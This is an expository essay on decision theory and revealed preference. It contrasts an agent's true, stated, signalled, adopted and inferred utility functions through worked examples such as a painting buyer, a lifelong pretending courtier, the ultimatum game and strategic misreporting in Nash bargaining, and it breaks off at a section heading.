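# True, stated and adopted utility functions, and what behaviour can reveal about preferences

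## Utility, preference and choice: the basic ideas

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a machine. Textbook models usually give each agent one utility function, which the agent knows and acts on. In practice, what an agent says, what she does and what she cares about may each fit a different utility function. For example, a house buyer may state a lower limit than the one she has in mind, and a voter may back her second choice because her favourite cannot win. Economists and philosophers have studied parts of this problem under separate names, such as misreporting, signalling, delegation and revealed preference. All of that work uses the same few ideas about what a preference is and what the numbers mean.

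### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference compares two things from somebody's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the basic form as "agent A prefers X to Y". Theorists usually start from a weaker relation, written x ≽ y, meaning that the agent prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, the agent strictly prefers x. If both hold, she is indifferent.

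Such comparisons form an ordering if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, so that x ≽ y or y ≽ x. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Real people violate both. Someone may be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda, which violates completeness. A coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar violates transitivity if, in a long row of cups that each have one more grain than the last, she is indifferent between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first to the thousandth. The best-known argument that rationality requires transitivity is the money pump. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes, can end up after three swaps with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less.

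Whether an agent's preferences count as consistent depends on how finely the options are described. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, observes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that nobody simply prefers coffee to beer; it depends on the hour, the meal and the weather. The description of each option therefore has to include everything that matters to the agent. But if the theorist may split options without limit, any inconsistency disappears, because "x when the alternative was y" and "x when the alternative was z" become two different options. Splitting needs a limit, and setting it requires a judgement about which differences it is reasonable to care about.

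Given a complete and transitive ordering over a finite list of options, numbers come almost for free. Hausman pictures an agent who writes her options on lined paper, better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Any numbering of the rows that rises with the page is an ordinal utility function. The numbers 1, 2, 3 do the job, and so do −5, 0 and 1,000. They carry no information beyond the order, and they do not measure pleasure. (With infinitely many options a further condition, continuity, comes in. A car buyer who ranks by fuel efficiency alone and looks at acceleration only to break ties can violate it.)

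Most actions can lead to any of several outcomes, each with some probability, so the agent has to rank gambles as well as sure things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, like Frank Ramsey before them, found conditions under which numbers can represent such a ranking. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and she must care only about the final odds, not how many stages the gamble has. She must also satisfy independence: if two gambles differ in a single prize, she prefers the gamble whose prize she likes better. Critics have mostly attacked independence, and some violations of it look reasonable. If all the conditions hold, there is a function u such that the agent ranks every gamble by its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

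We can measure a person's utilities by offering her gambles. Suppose she likes a holiday by the sea best, then one in the hills, then staying at home. We can set u(sea) = 1 and u(home) = 0, which only fixes the scale. We then offer her a choice between the hills for certain and a gamble between the sea and home, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens at a 70 per cent chance of the sea, then u(hills) = 0.7.

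The function 2u + 3 gives the sea 5, the hills 4.4 and home 3. Its expected value for any gamble is twice the old expected value plus three, so it puts all gambles in the same order and represents the same woman's preferences. The same is true of every function au + b with a positive, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. The function u² gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the three holidays in the same order but changes the order of some gambles. For example, a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the sea and a 40 per cent chance of home has an expected value of 0.6 under both functions. The hills have a value of 0.7 under u but 0.49 under u², so the gamble ranks below the hills under u and above them under u².

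Two utility functions therefore differ in substance only if they rank some pair of options, possibly gambles, differently. Consider a buyer for whom a painting is worth 100. Her utility is 100 − p if she buys at price p, and zero if she does not. A second function that gives 60 − p for buying and zero for not buying is not a rescaling of the first, because at a price of 80 she gains 20 by buying under the first function and loses 20 under the second. The two functions favour the same choice at prices below 60 or above 100, so only offers between those prices can distinguish them. If she instead reported 2(100 − p) + 3 for buying and 3 for not buying, she would not misrepresent her preferences, because this only rescales and shifts the first function.

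### Reading preferences off choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without any appeal to the mind, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Economists can observe purchases but not preferences. If a shopper picks x when she could have had y, Samuelson's followers say that she has revealed a preference for x over y. Revealed preference in this sense is the ranking that an observer infers from choices by assuming that people choose what they prefer.

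The assumption can be tested only if choices must be consistent with one another, and the weak axiom of revealed preference is the minimum consistency requirement. Under this axiom, if an agent chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y and rejects x when both are available. In a shop, prices and the budget determine which options are available. Suppose Ada and Ben each have 12 to spend on bread and cheese, and prices change between two weeks. The table gives the cost of each basket at each week's prices.

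| Basket | Week 1: bread 1, cheese 2 | Week 2: bread 2, cheese 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: 4 bread, 4 cheese | 12 (she buys this) | 12 |
| Ada: 2 bread, 8 cheese | 18 | 12 (she buys this) |
| Ben: 2 bread, 5 cheese | 12 (he buys this) | 9 |
| Ben: 5 bread, 2 cheese | 9 | 12 (he buys this) |

Ada satisfies the axiom. In week 2 she could afford either of her baskets and chose the one with more cheese. In week 1 that basket cost 18, which was more than she could spend, so buying the other one does not contradict her choice in week 2. Ben violates the axiom because he could afford both of his baskets each week but chose a different one each time. No fixed ranking that places one basket strictly above the other produces both purchases.

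If an agent's choices obey the weak axiom over every possible menu, she behaves as if she were maximising a complete and transitive ranking, which an observer can construct from those choices. The observer writes xRy when the agent chooses x from some menu that includes y. R is complete because she must choose something from the menu of x and y alone. To show that R is transitive, suppose that xRy and yRz, and that she chooses from a menu of all three. If z is among her picks, the axiom implies that y is too, and if y is among them, it implies that x is too. So x is always among her picks, which means that xRz.

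A person can choose as if she were maximising a utility function that doesn't reflect what she cares about. The buyer from before could accept every price up to 60 and refuse every higher price for years. Her choices would satisfy the weak axiom and reveal a value of 60. Such consistency is evidence that some ranking guides her choices, but it leaves open whether that ranking is what she cares about. Inconsistent choices don't prove that a person lacks a ranking, either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl, but takes the apple when the bowl also holds an orange. Her choices violate the weak axiom, but they make sense if she prefers not to take the last piece of fruit. Philosophers have other objections to defining preference by choice, chiefly that choices also depend on beliefs.

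### Private information and strategy

The gap between 100 and 60 can persist because only the buyer knows about the 100. Private information is what one party to a deal knows and the others do not, and a person's own limit is the standard example. Reporting on the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, the Irish Times described a company that says it will provide a service only for $200, though it would profit at $150. Its customer claims a limit of $100 but would pay $170. Any price between $150 and $170 would leave both better off, but if each side holds to its stated terms, they never trade.

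A player's best reply is the strategy that gives her the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies, so it depends on what she expects them to do. In the procedure in *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), a buyer and a seller each write down a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Suppose the painting's buyer knows that the seller will write 40. If she writes 100, her true value, she pays 70 and gains 30. If she writes 60, she pays 50 and gains 50. Her best reply is 40, which gains her 60, because she would lose the painting if she wrote anything lower.

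A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that at least one exists whenever finitely many players each have finitely many strategies and may randomise among them. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an "announcement test", which checks whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at once. Suppose the seller in the sealed-bid procedure values the painting at 30. If both write 60, they are in equilibrium. The buyer gains 40 and the seller 30, and either could get a better price only by writing a figure that prevents the sale. Both writing 45 and both writing 90 are also equilibria, so the concept alone does not predict the price.

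In that example, each side can foresee the other's bid. The economist John Harsanyi extended Nash's idea to games in which players do not know one another's preferences. In these games, a strategy is a rule that assigns a bid to every value a player might have. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* derives an equilibrium in which a party's offer depends on its own limit and its estimate of the other side's. Players do not always misstate their preferences in equilibrium. Holt and Roth describe the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to hospital posts, whose designers built it so that applicants do best by listing their true preferences.

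### One painting, five utility functions

A buyer values a painting at 100 but tells the dealer it is worth 60 to her. When the dealer offers it at 80, she walks away. Later she sends a delegate with orders to act as if the painting were worth 60. Another customer, who has watched all this, concludes that she values it at 60.

Her true utility function, which represents what she herself counts as better or worse, assigns the painting 100. Philosophers dispute what makes a function the true one, but this example simply assumes the 100. Her stated function is the 60 she reports. Her signalled function is the one her observable actions lead others to attribute to her. On its own, walking away from 80 suggests only that she values the painting below 80, and the dealer arrives at 60 by combining that with what she said. Her adopted function is the 60 that the delegate acts on because doing so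 serves another end, getting a lower price. The inferred function is the watcher's conclusion.

The 60s carry different risks for her. Saying 60 does not bind her, so she can still pay 75. If she walks away at 80, she gives up a gain of 20 unless a better offer follows. If the dealer calls her back at 65, for example, she gains 35. Sending a delegate who takes his orders literally commits her more, because if the dealer will not go below 75, the delegate comes home without a painting that she would have been glad to buy.

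In this story the true function differs from all the others. Small changes separate the remaining pairs.

| Pair | A change that separates them |
|---|---|
| Stated and signalled | She says 60, then buys at 75. |
| Stated and adopted | She tells the dealer 60 and gives the delegate a limit of 90. |
| Stated and inferred | The watcher takes her 60 for haggling and guesses 95. |
| Signalled and adopted | The delegate has a limit of 60 but hears only one price, 90. He refuses, and the dealers present put his limit at 85. |
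| Signalled and inferred | The dealers take her exit to mean 70. The watcher knows that she owns three works by the same painter, and settles on 100. |
| Adopted and inferred | The delegate really will stop at 60. The watcher thinks he is bluffing and expects him to go to 80. |

The same refusal at 80 can also have different causes. In the original story the buyer lies. She knows that the painting is worth 100 to her but says 60 to deceive the dealer. A sincere buyer might say 60 by mistake. She may misjudge her own preferences, and realise that she would have paid 100 only when a rival tries to buy the painting. Or she may know her preferences but mistake an original for a copy, which would be worth 60 to her.

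A buyer may also refuse because of some other preference. Suppose she has promised her partner to spend no more than 60. In everyday speech, she prefers the painting but keeps her word. Economists would say that she prefers keeping the promise to buying the painting at 80, since on Hausman's account preference in economics covers every consideration the agent thinks relevant. Her refusal then matches her true utility function, and the 100 was only a partial preference, a ranking in one respect. Whether there is a divergence here thus depends on which ranking we call her preference. Some theorists deny that people have a total ranking in advance, and hold that they construct one when a choice or a question requires it. None of these descriptions of the buyer fits the delegate. He does not lie by refusing, he may know what the painting is, and his own taste in art is irrelevant.

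Anyone who infers what people want from how they behave has to choose among such explanations, usually without saying so. Hausman cites a 2011 study of Kenyan households in which economists used what families would pay to protect their water sources to calculate what they would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. The calculation depends on what the parents believe about water and disease. A parent who does not connect the two may pay little even though she cares a great deal, and one who expects to be charged the amount she reveals has a reason to look less willing to pay than she is. An auctioneer setting a reserve price faces the same difficulty, as does an engineer whose program estimates a person's goals from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). If they mistake a bargaining position for a preference, they will act as if someone values the painting at 60 when nobody does.

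## What makes a utility function the true one

Behaviourists about preference would object to the painting example's assumption that the buyer's true value was 100. They hold that a preference is a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose, and that a utility function is a compact description of that pattern. On this view, a buyer can still lie about her preferences, because what she says can differ from what she chooses, but she cannot spend her life acting on one utility function while truly having a different one.

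On this argument, to prefer x to y is to be disposed to choose x over y. Anything an agent acts on, whether greed, habit or a plan to mislead, affects her dispositions. So an observer who has described all her dispositions has described everything she acts on, and a further "true" function would make no difference to what she does.

What makes a utility function the true one depends heavily on which choices count. Suppose the buyer refuses to pay 80 and never gets another offer. If only her actual choices count, she preferred her money to the painting at that price, and she never had a true valuation of 100. If hypothetical choices count too, she may be disposed to pay 95 if the dealer makes it his last offer, and then the valuation of 100 is still a fact about her dispositions. A behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices has to say what she would choose in situations she never meets,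 and it is hard to do that without saying something about her mind.

### Evidence and what it is evidence of

Samuelson wanted to rid economics of things nobody can observe. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version of his programme in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: economists should test their theories only against choices, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should represent people as maximising something.

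Dietrich and List reply that the evidence for a theory is different from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about the people who cooked with them. An economist could likewise accept that choices are her only evidence and still hold that they are evidence of something else. The evidence also doesn't have to stay limited to choices, since other sciences have often learned to observe what they once could only postulate.

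Gul and Pesendorfer also give the behaviourist argument too little support. As Dietrich and List read them, they deny that mental states belong in economics as a science, but they need not deny that people have them. An economist could leave mental states out of her work and still think, when buying a painting, that the dealer is hiding his real price.

### Choices that depend on the menu

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave examples in which a person's choices don't fit any single ranking, even though the person isn't hiding anything. In one, a man offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one because taking the largest would be rude. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one, so no utility function over apples fits both choices.

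An observer can account for the guest's choices by including the menu in the description of each option. Suppose he values the large, medium and small apples at 3, 2 and 1 for their size, but loses 2.5 if he takes the largest on offer. With all three apples in the bowl, the values are 0.5, 2 and 1, so he takes the medium one. Without the large apple, the medium one is worth −0.5 and the small one 1, so he takes the small one.

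However, a guest would make the same choices if he followed a rule of manners without weighing anything, or if he found the rule absurd but wanted another invitation. Dietrich and List argue that explanations that imply the same choices can still differ in fact, because they involve different thought processes and may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, the guest who wants another invitation would take the large apple if he learned that his host found good manners tiresome.

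In another of Sen's cases, a woman would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home. When he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she goes home. She likes tea as much as before, but she has learned something about her host from the offer of cocaine. An observer who knew only her choices could not tell this change of belief from a change of taste.

### Beliefs, and outcomes that nobody chooses

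Hausman's general objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. His example in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She is only drugged, so he could have eloped with her. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet. Hausman rejects the reply a behaviourist might give, that Romeo did prefer death in the technical sense economists give "preference", because economists do not use the word that way. When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons rose sharply, because Hillary Clinton had proposed to close them. Economists explain this by citing investors' beliefs and their preference for higher returns, even though nobody can simply choose a higher return.

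Game theory raises a related problem, because predicting what a player will do can require knowing how they rank outcomes they never choose between. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy proposes to Elizabeth and she turns him down. As Hausman models the scene, Darcy likes acceptance best, not proposing second best and refusal least. Elizabeth likes refusing best and accepting least. Her answer reveals that she prefers refusing to accepting. But Darcy never chooses between acceptance and refusal, because that choice is hers. To predict whether he will propose, we need to know how he ranks the outcomes and how likely he thinks each answer is. The sealed-bid sale raises the same problem, because each side's bid depends on how it values a sale at prices it cannot set alone.

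The natural reply is that Darcy would choose acceptance if the choice were his. Hausman points out that nobody can observe a hypothetical choice, so this reply gives up the original advantage of talking about choices. It also makes the account depend on beliefs again. If King Charles had a blue button that kept the United States in NATO and a red one that took it out, we could not say which he would press without knowing what he believed the buttons did.

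### Behaviourism with beliefs allowed

Some defenders of revealed preference accept this point about belief. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that economists must consult an agent's beliefs to describe her options, but that her preferences can still be patterns of choice among those options. Romeo believes he is choosing between death and a life without Juliet, so his choice shows how he ranks those two but not how he ranks eloping with her.

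According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Thoma requires these descriptions to be consistent with what the agent believes about her options and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change her choice. Beck objects that the features that meet the second requirement are the ones the agent's motives respond to. An economist who looks for them is therefore collecting information about motives without calling it that.

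A defender could answer that we can learn that a feature matters without knowing why. Even so, Thoma's condition allows for a hidden function. Suppose the painting's buyer would refuse a price of 80 in front of the dealer but accept it if he could never learn who had bought the picture. Buying in view of the dealer and buying in secret are then different options, and her utility function covers both. Someone who has only seen her in the shop knows part of that function, and the rest is hidden from him even if it consists only of dispositions.

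Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a further reason to identify preferences with choices. She notes that people choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or calculation, and that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice can cover all of these. She also thinks that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to match anything in people's heads. Suppose a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To treat her choices as consistent, a theorist has to say that she prefers coffee to tea on days without important meetings, if everything else is the same. The woman may never have formed such an attitude. Her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm explain her behaviour, and Thoma thinks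 that observers can infer such simpler desires from the pattern of choices. She therefore uses "preference" for the pattern, without denying that something explains it.

Beck reverses the coffee example by imagining an observer who sees the woman only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea is a good summary of the choices he has seen, but it is wrong as an account of what produces them, because it rules out a decision process in which meetings matter. This also creates a difficulty for Vredenburgh (2020), who argues in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that revealed preferences can explain choices without causing them, if explanation means unification, or bringing many facts under few patterns. "She prefers coffee" is the simplest pattern in the choices the observer has seen, yet he would still be surprised when she chose tea on a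 day with a meeting.

### Real states or best interpretations

Mentalists hold that preferences are real states of mind. Dietrich and List support this view with a comparison to physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist, though nobody sees one directly, because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decisions likewise contain functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. Dietrich and List argue that economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist, unless they doubt those theories. They draw on functionalism, which holds that something is a preference because of the part it plays in motivating action, so it does not have to be a separate object in the brain.

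This argument supports the existence of preferences, but we cannot use it to work out which ones a person has. When several explanations fit a person's choices, Dietrich and List recommend wider evidence, such as new choice situations and verbal reports. Such evidence helps with the polite guest, who has no reason to mislead anyone, but it helps less with someone who is deceiving her observers, because she can make her reports match her pretence.

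Interpretivists hold instead that an agent has the beliefs and preferences that the best overall interpretation gives her. One source of this view is the philosopher David Lewis. In his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, he described decision theory, in a passage that Thoma quotes, as a "systematic exposition of the consequences of certain well-chosen platitudes" about belief, desire and choice. In the same paper, he imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Besides fitting Karl's movements, the interpretation should give him beliefs that suit his evidence and desires that are reasonable for someone with his history, and these should together give him reasons for what he does.

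Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He cited a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the program's code specified that aim, but the description fitted how it played.

An interpretivist can explain a buyer who lies about how much a painting is worth to her. If it is worth 100 to her and she is bargaining, it makes sense that she says 60 and would pay 75. If it is worth only 60 to her, her willingness to pay 75 is unexplained. The harder case is when two interpretations do equally well. Dennett accepted that this could happen and that no deeper fact would then settle the matter. Lewis thought that two perfect but conflicting solutions would only show that we had overlooked a constraint. The disagreement matters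 in practice because it is easy to construct different pairs of beliefs and utilities that produce the same behaviour.

### What people would prefer if they made no mistakes

Some economists use "true preference" in another sense, to mean what a person would prefer under better conditions. Harsanyi distinguished manifest from true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are those that show in her behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

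The buyer who mistakes an original for a copy has a manifest value of 60 and, in Harsanyi's sense, a true value of 100, although she has never thought of paying that much for it. The buyer who lies already has the 100 in mind. The two cases look alike to the dealer, although the first buyer needs information and the second needs a reason to be honest.

John Beshears and his co-authors used the idealised sense in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), where they call the preferences that represent a person's actual interests her normative preferences. In their view, choices are most likely to depart from these when people passively accept a default, face a complex decision, lack experience, are targeted by marketing or must weigh the present against the future.

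If choices are unreliable, economists need some way to correct them. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, examines a method that Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 for health surveys. It also applies to the woman from before, whose utilities are 1 for the sea, 0.7 for the hills and 0 for home. Suppose she has already booked the hills, so she sees a gamble between the sea and home as a chance to gain 0.3 or lose 0.7, and she counts losses double. If p is the chance of the sea, she is indifferent between the gamble and the hills when 0.3p = 2 × 0.7 × (1 − p), so p is about 0.82. An economist who ignored the doubling would record the utility of the hills as 0.82. The method estimates how strongly she reacts to losses and how she distorts probabilities, then removes both effects to recover 0.7.

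Expected utility theory can't show that 0.7 is what she truly prefers. Sugden points out that the theory only requires preferences to be consistent with one another. Many rankings are consistent, and the theory has no concept of a true one. He thinks the method makes better sense as regularisation. A public health service needs consistent figures to divide its budget, and it can construct them from inconsistent answers as long as it admits that the standard of consistency is its own.

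Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the wider practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes. They cite an experiment in which students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems unreasonable to value the mug so differently depending on how the question is put, but that doesn't make either figure a mistake. To call one of them true, economists have to imagine that each person contains a rational agent with complete and stable preferences, and that ordinary psychology distorts how those preferences show up in the person's choices. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be complete.

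They illustrate the point with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front. Suppose Joe had unlimited intelligence, information and self-control, but the same feelings. He would know exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this knowledge did not settle which was better overall, he would break no rule of reasoning by taking whatever was in front. If we insisted that a rational Joe must have a fixed ranking, he might have to make one up, and that ranking would not be evidence of what ordinary Joe wants.

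The critique has limits, some of which its proponents accept. They agree that households which overpay for energy because the tariffs are confusing would presumably rather pay less. The critique also does not apply to the lying buyer, because her value of 100 already affects how she acts by setting the highest price she would accept. Joe's ideal ranking of cake and fruit, by contrast, may affect nothing. Evidence of a concealed preference therefore differs from evidence of an idealised one, and doubts about evidence of idealised preferences are no reason to think that people cannot hide what they want.

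### The lifelong pretender

The hardest case for anyone who believes in hidden preferences is an agent who hides them all his life. A courtier might love books and be bored by hunting, but serve a king who exiles anyone who does not hunt. Suppose a day in the library is worth 10 to him, a day's hunting 2 and exile −100. If he thought that the chance of being caught in the library was p, a day there would have an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p, so he would hunt whenever p was above about 7 per cent. He believes until he dies that spies watch every room, so he hunts every day. An enthusiast at the same court, for whom hunting is worth 10 and reading 2, always makes the same choices as he does.

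A behaviourist who counts only actual choices has to say they have the same preferences. One who counts hypothetical choices can tell them apart, because the courtier would go to the library if he believed nobody would know. He has this disposition even though he never believes that, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

Hausman and other mentalists say the courtier prefers hunting at court to reading followed by exile, and would like reading without exile best. His case also exposes the mistake in the behaviourist argument. Whatever he acts on does affect his behaviour, and his true utility function, combined with his fear of exile, leads him to hunt every morning. But a different function combined with different beliefs can produce the same behaviour, so a complete record of what he did would not show which function he had.

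An interpretivist's answer depends on what evidence the interpreter may use. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about the courtier, including facts about his brain, and could presumably find the fear. An interpreter who knows only his public conduct would probably conclude that he loves hunting, since that is the simpler explanation. If only public conduct counted, a perfect pretender would really have the preference he was faking. Interpretivists can avoid this result by also counting how he would behave if, say, the king died.

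A well-informed courtier would hunt if the spies exist and stay in the library if they don't. Under Harsanyi's idealised preferences, whether he "truly" prefers a day's hunting to a day's reading would therefore depend, strangely, on whether the king has spies, unless we ask about the activities apart from their consequences.

None of these views easily settles one version of the case. After forty years, the courtier might hunt even if he were sure he was alone. He may have come to like hunting, in which case the adopted function has become his own, or he may only have stopped asking himself whether he likes it.

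### Fairness in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If she accepts, they divide it as he proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about how much money she gets from the game would accept any positive offer, but many people refuse low ones. Suppose the sum is 10, and Clara refuses offers of 2 and 3 but accepts 4.

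Fairness may be part of what she wants. If her utility is her own money minus how much more the proposer gets than she does, an offer of 2 is worth 2 − 6 = −4 to her, an offer of 3 is worth −1 and an offer of 4 is worth 2. Refusing is worth 0, so she accepts only the offer of 4.

Alternatively, she may care only about money and expect to play four more rounds with people who have heard how she behaved. If she accepts 2 or 3 now, she expects the same amount in each later round, for a total of 10 or 15. If she refuses, she expects later offers of 4, for a total of 16. If the offer is already 4, she accepts it and makes 20. Her choices are the same as before, but fairness now appears only in her conduct and not in her utility function.

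Clara might also refuse money, despite disliking doing so, because she thinks nobody should reward greed. On Hausman's account, this principle is part of her preferences, like the buyer's promise to her partner, so it belongs in her utility function just as a taste for equal shares would. A concern for reputation does not put fairness in her utility function, because it affects her choice through her beliefs about later offers. Dietrich and List would also want to separate the principle from the taste, since different thought processes may lie behind them.

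A behaviourist can use the utility function with the fairness term to summarise Clara's refusals, whatever their cause. It will predict wrongly if she is protecting her reputation and one day plays a single anonymous round. To avoid the error, he has to treat refusing when others will hear about it and refusing when they won't as different options. An interpretivist would look at the rest of her life, for example at whether she objects to unfair divisions that benefit her. Harsanyi would ask whether she would still refuse once her anger had passed. If she would not, Infante and colleagues could ask why her preference when calm has more authority than her preference when angry.

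### What would it choose if nobody could find out?

Both hard cases suggest the same test, which is to ask what the agent would choose if her options and other beliefs stayed the same but she were certain that nobody would ever learn her choice. If she would choose differently, her actual choice depended on the prospect of being found out. The courtier would go to the library. Clara would take the 2 if she had only been protecting her reputation, and refuse it if she cared about fairness for its own sake.

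The test depends on what the agent believes, so privacy alone is not enough. An empty library does not help if the courtier thinks a spy is behind the curtain. We would have to remove a belief that has shaped his whole life, and he might not have the same tastes without it.

Someone who behaves differently in private was not necessarily pretending in public. Sen's guest takes the biggest apple when he is alone, but at the table he may sincerely prefer to leave it for someone else. A singer who performs only before an audience is not pretending to enjoy singing in public. For such people the audience is part of the outcome, so acting in private removes something they care about.

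Unchanged behaviour does not prove sincerity either. The delegate with orders to stop at 60 would refuse a price of 80 even if nobody were watching, because he is following instructions, and the painting may be worth 100 to the woman who sent him. The buyer who mistakes the original for a copy would also refuse. Clara may turn down 2 in an anonymous game only because she has always lived in places where others would hear about her choice, and has never learned to act differently. The test can detect a fear of discovery, but people also act against their own preferences, or those of the person they represent, for other reasons.

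Finally, the test is difficult to run honestly. If an experimenter records Clara's choice, he knows what she chose. He can promise her anonymity, but that only works if she believes him. He can hide the recording instead, but then he is deceiving her. A suspicious agent will treat any promise of secrecy as a possible trap, and the agents with the most to hide have the most reason to be suspicious.

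## Stated utility: when it pays to misreport preferences

The painting's buyer says 60 because she expects the dealer to use her figure to set the price. Anyone who reports preferences to someone who will act on them may have a reason to lie, whether the listener is a dealer, an election officer or an AI system that learns from feedback. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when such lies benefit the person telling them. The simplest case is a bargain where both sides have agreed to follow a formula.

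### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from a deal that both must accept. Suppose an agreement gives them utilities u₁ and u₂, and failure to agree gives them d₁ and d₂. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), among those that leave neither worse off than no deal.

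The Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that meets four conditions (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). No other agreement may make one person better off without making the other worse off. If the two people's situations are symmetrical, they must gain equally. Rescaling either utility function, say from u to 2u + 3, must not change the agreement. And if they would choose a deal from a list, they must still choose it when other deals are removed from the list.

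Suppose Xenia and Yusuf have one unit of some good to divide, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Xenia's utility from a share x is x, and Yusuf's from a share y is √y. Yusuf is more cautious, because he values a quarter of the unit for certain as much as a coin toss for all of it (√¼ = ½), whereas Xenia would need half for certain. If both report honestly, the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their utilities, x√(1 − x). The derivative is zero when 2(1 − x) = x, so Xenia gets 2/3 and Yusuf 1/3. If Yusuf instead reports his utility as y, the solution maximises x(1 − x), and each gets 1/2. His true utility rises from about 0.58 to 0.71, and hers falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

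Yusuf has lied about how he ranks gambles, but not about which shares he prefers, since more is better under both functions. The lie works because a bargainer who dislikes risk will give up more to avoid ending with nothing, so the product formula gives him a smaller share. Kıbrıs uses the same two functions for a country negotiating a tariff with the European Union, and treats the choice of report as a game. Yusuf's share depends on his and Xenia's reports as follows.

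| | Xenia reports x | Xenia reports √x |
|---|---|---|
| Yusuf reports y | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Yusuf reports √y | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Yusuf does better by reporting y, whatever Xenia reports. Lying is therefore his dominant strategy, which in game theory means a strategy that is at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. Xenia's dominant strategy is to tell the truth.

*Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1977) and *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) established the general result. It assumes that everyone knows how each party orders the possible shares, and that the parties may report only concave functions, under which no gamble is worth more than its average outcome. Under the Nash rule, each party's dominant strategy is then to report the least concave function that fits the known order. With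 a single good, that function is a straight line, so both parties report it and divide the good equally, however cautious they are. An observer therefore learns nothing about their attitudes to risk from their reports.

In *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, Gómez (2003) sees no reason why a liar would only claim to be cautious. His model also lets the parties claim to enjoy risk. If the utilities possible under their reports do not form the convex set that the Nash rule needs, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Neither party then has a dominant strategy any longer. Any efficient division that both like at least as much as the coin toss can be an equilibrium, so Yusuf could get anything from a quarter to a half, and may do worse than the third he would get if both were honest.

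Committing to a report first also helps. The Nash rule gives each party at least half of the highest utility on her reported scale, so Xenia could report a function on which 0.7 of the unit is worth half as much as the whole. Yusuf can then either get at most 0.3 under the rule or force the coin toss. A share of 0.3 is worth √0.3, or about 0.55, to him, and the toss is worth 0.5, so he does best to accept 0.3.

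When there are several goods to divide, people can also lie about which they prefer. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies this case, and *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends its results to trade between people who already own goods. Here too, the parties no longer have dominant strategies. But for a wide class of bargaining rules, if two parties both report linear utilities in equilibrium, then even if both are lying, they reach a division that a competitive market could have produced from an equal split, given their true preferences.

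### A liar who knows his partner

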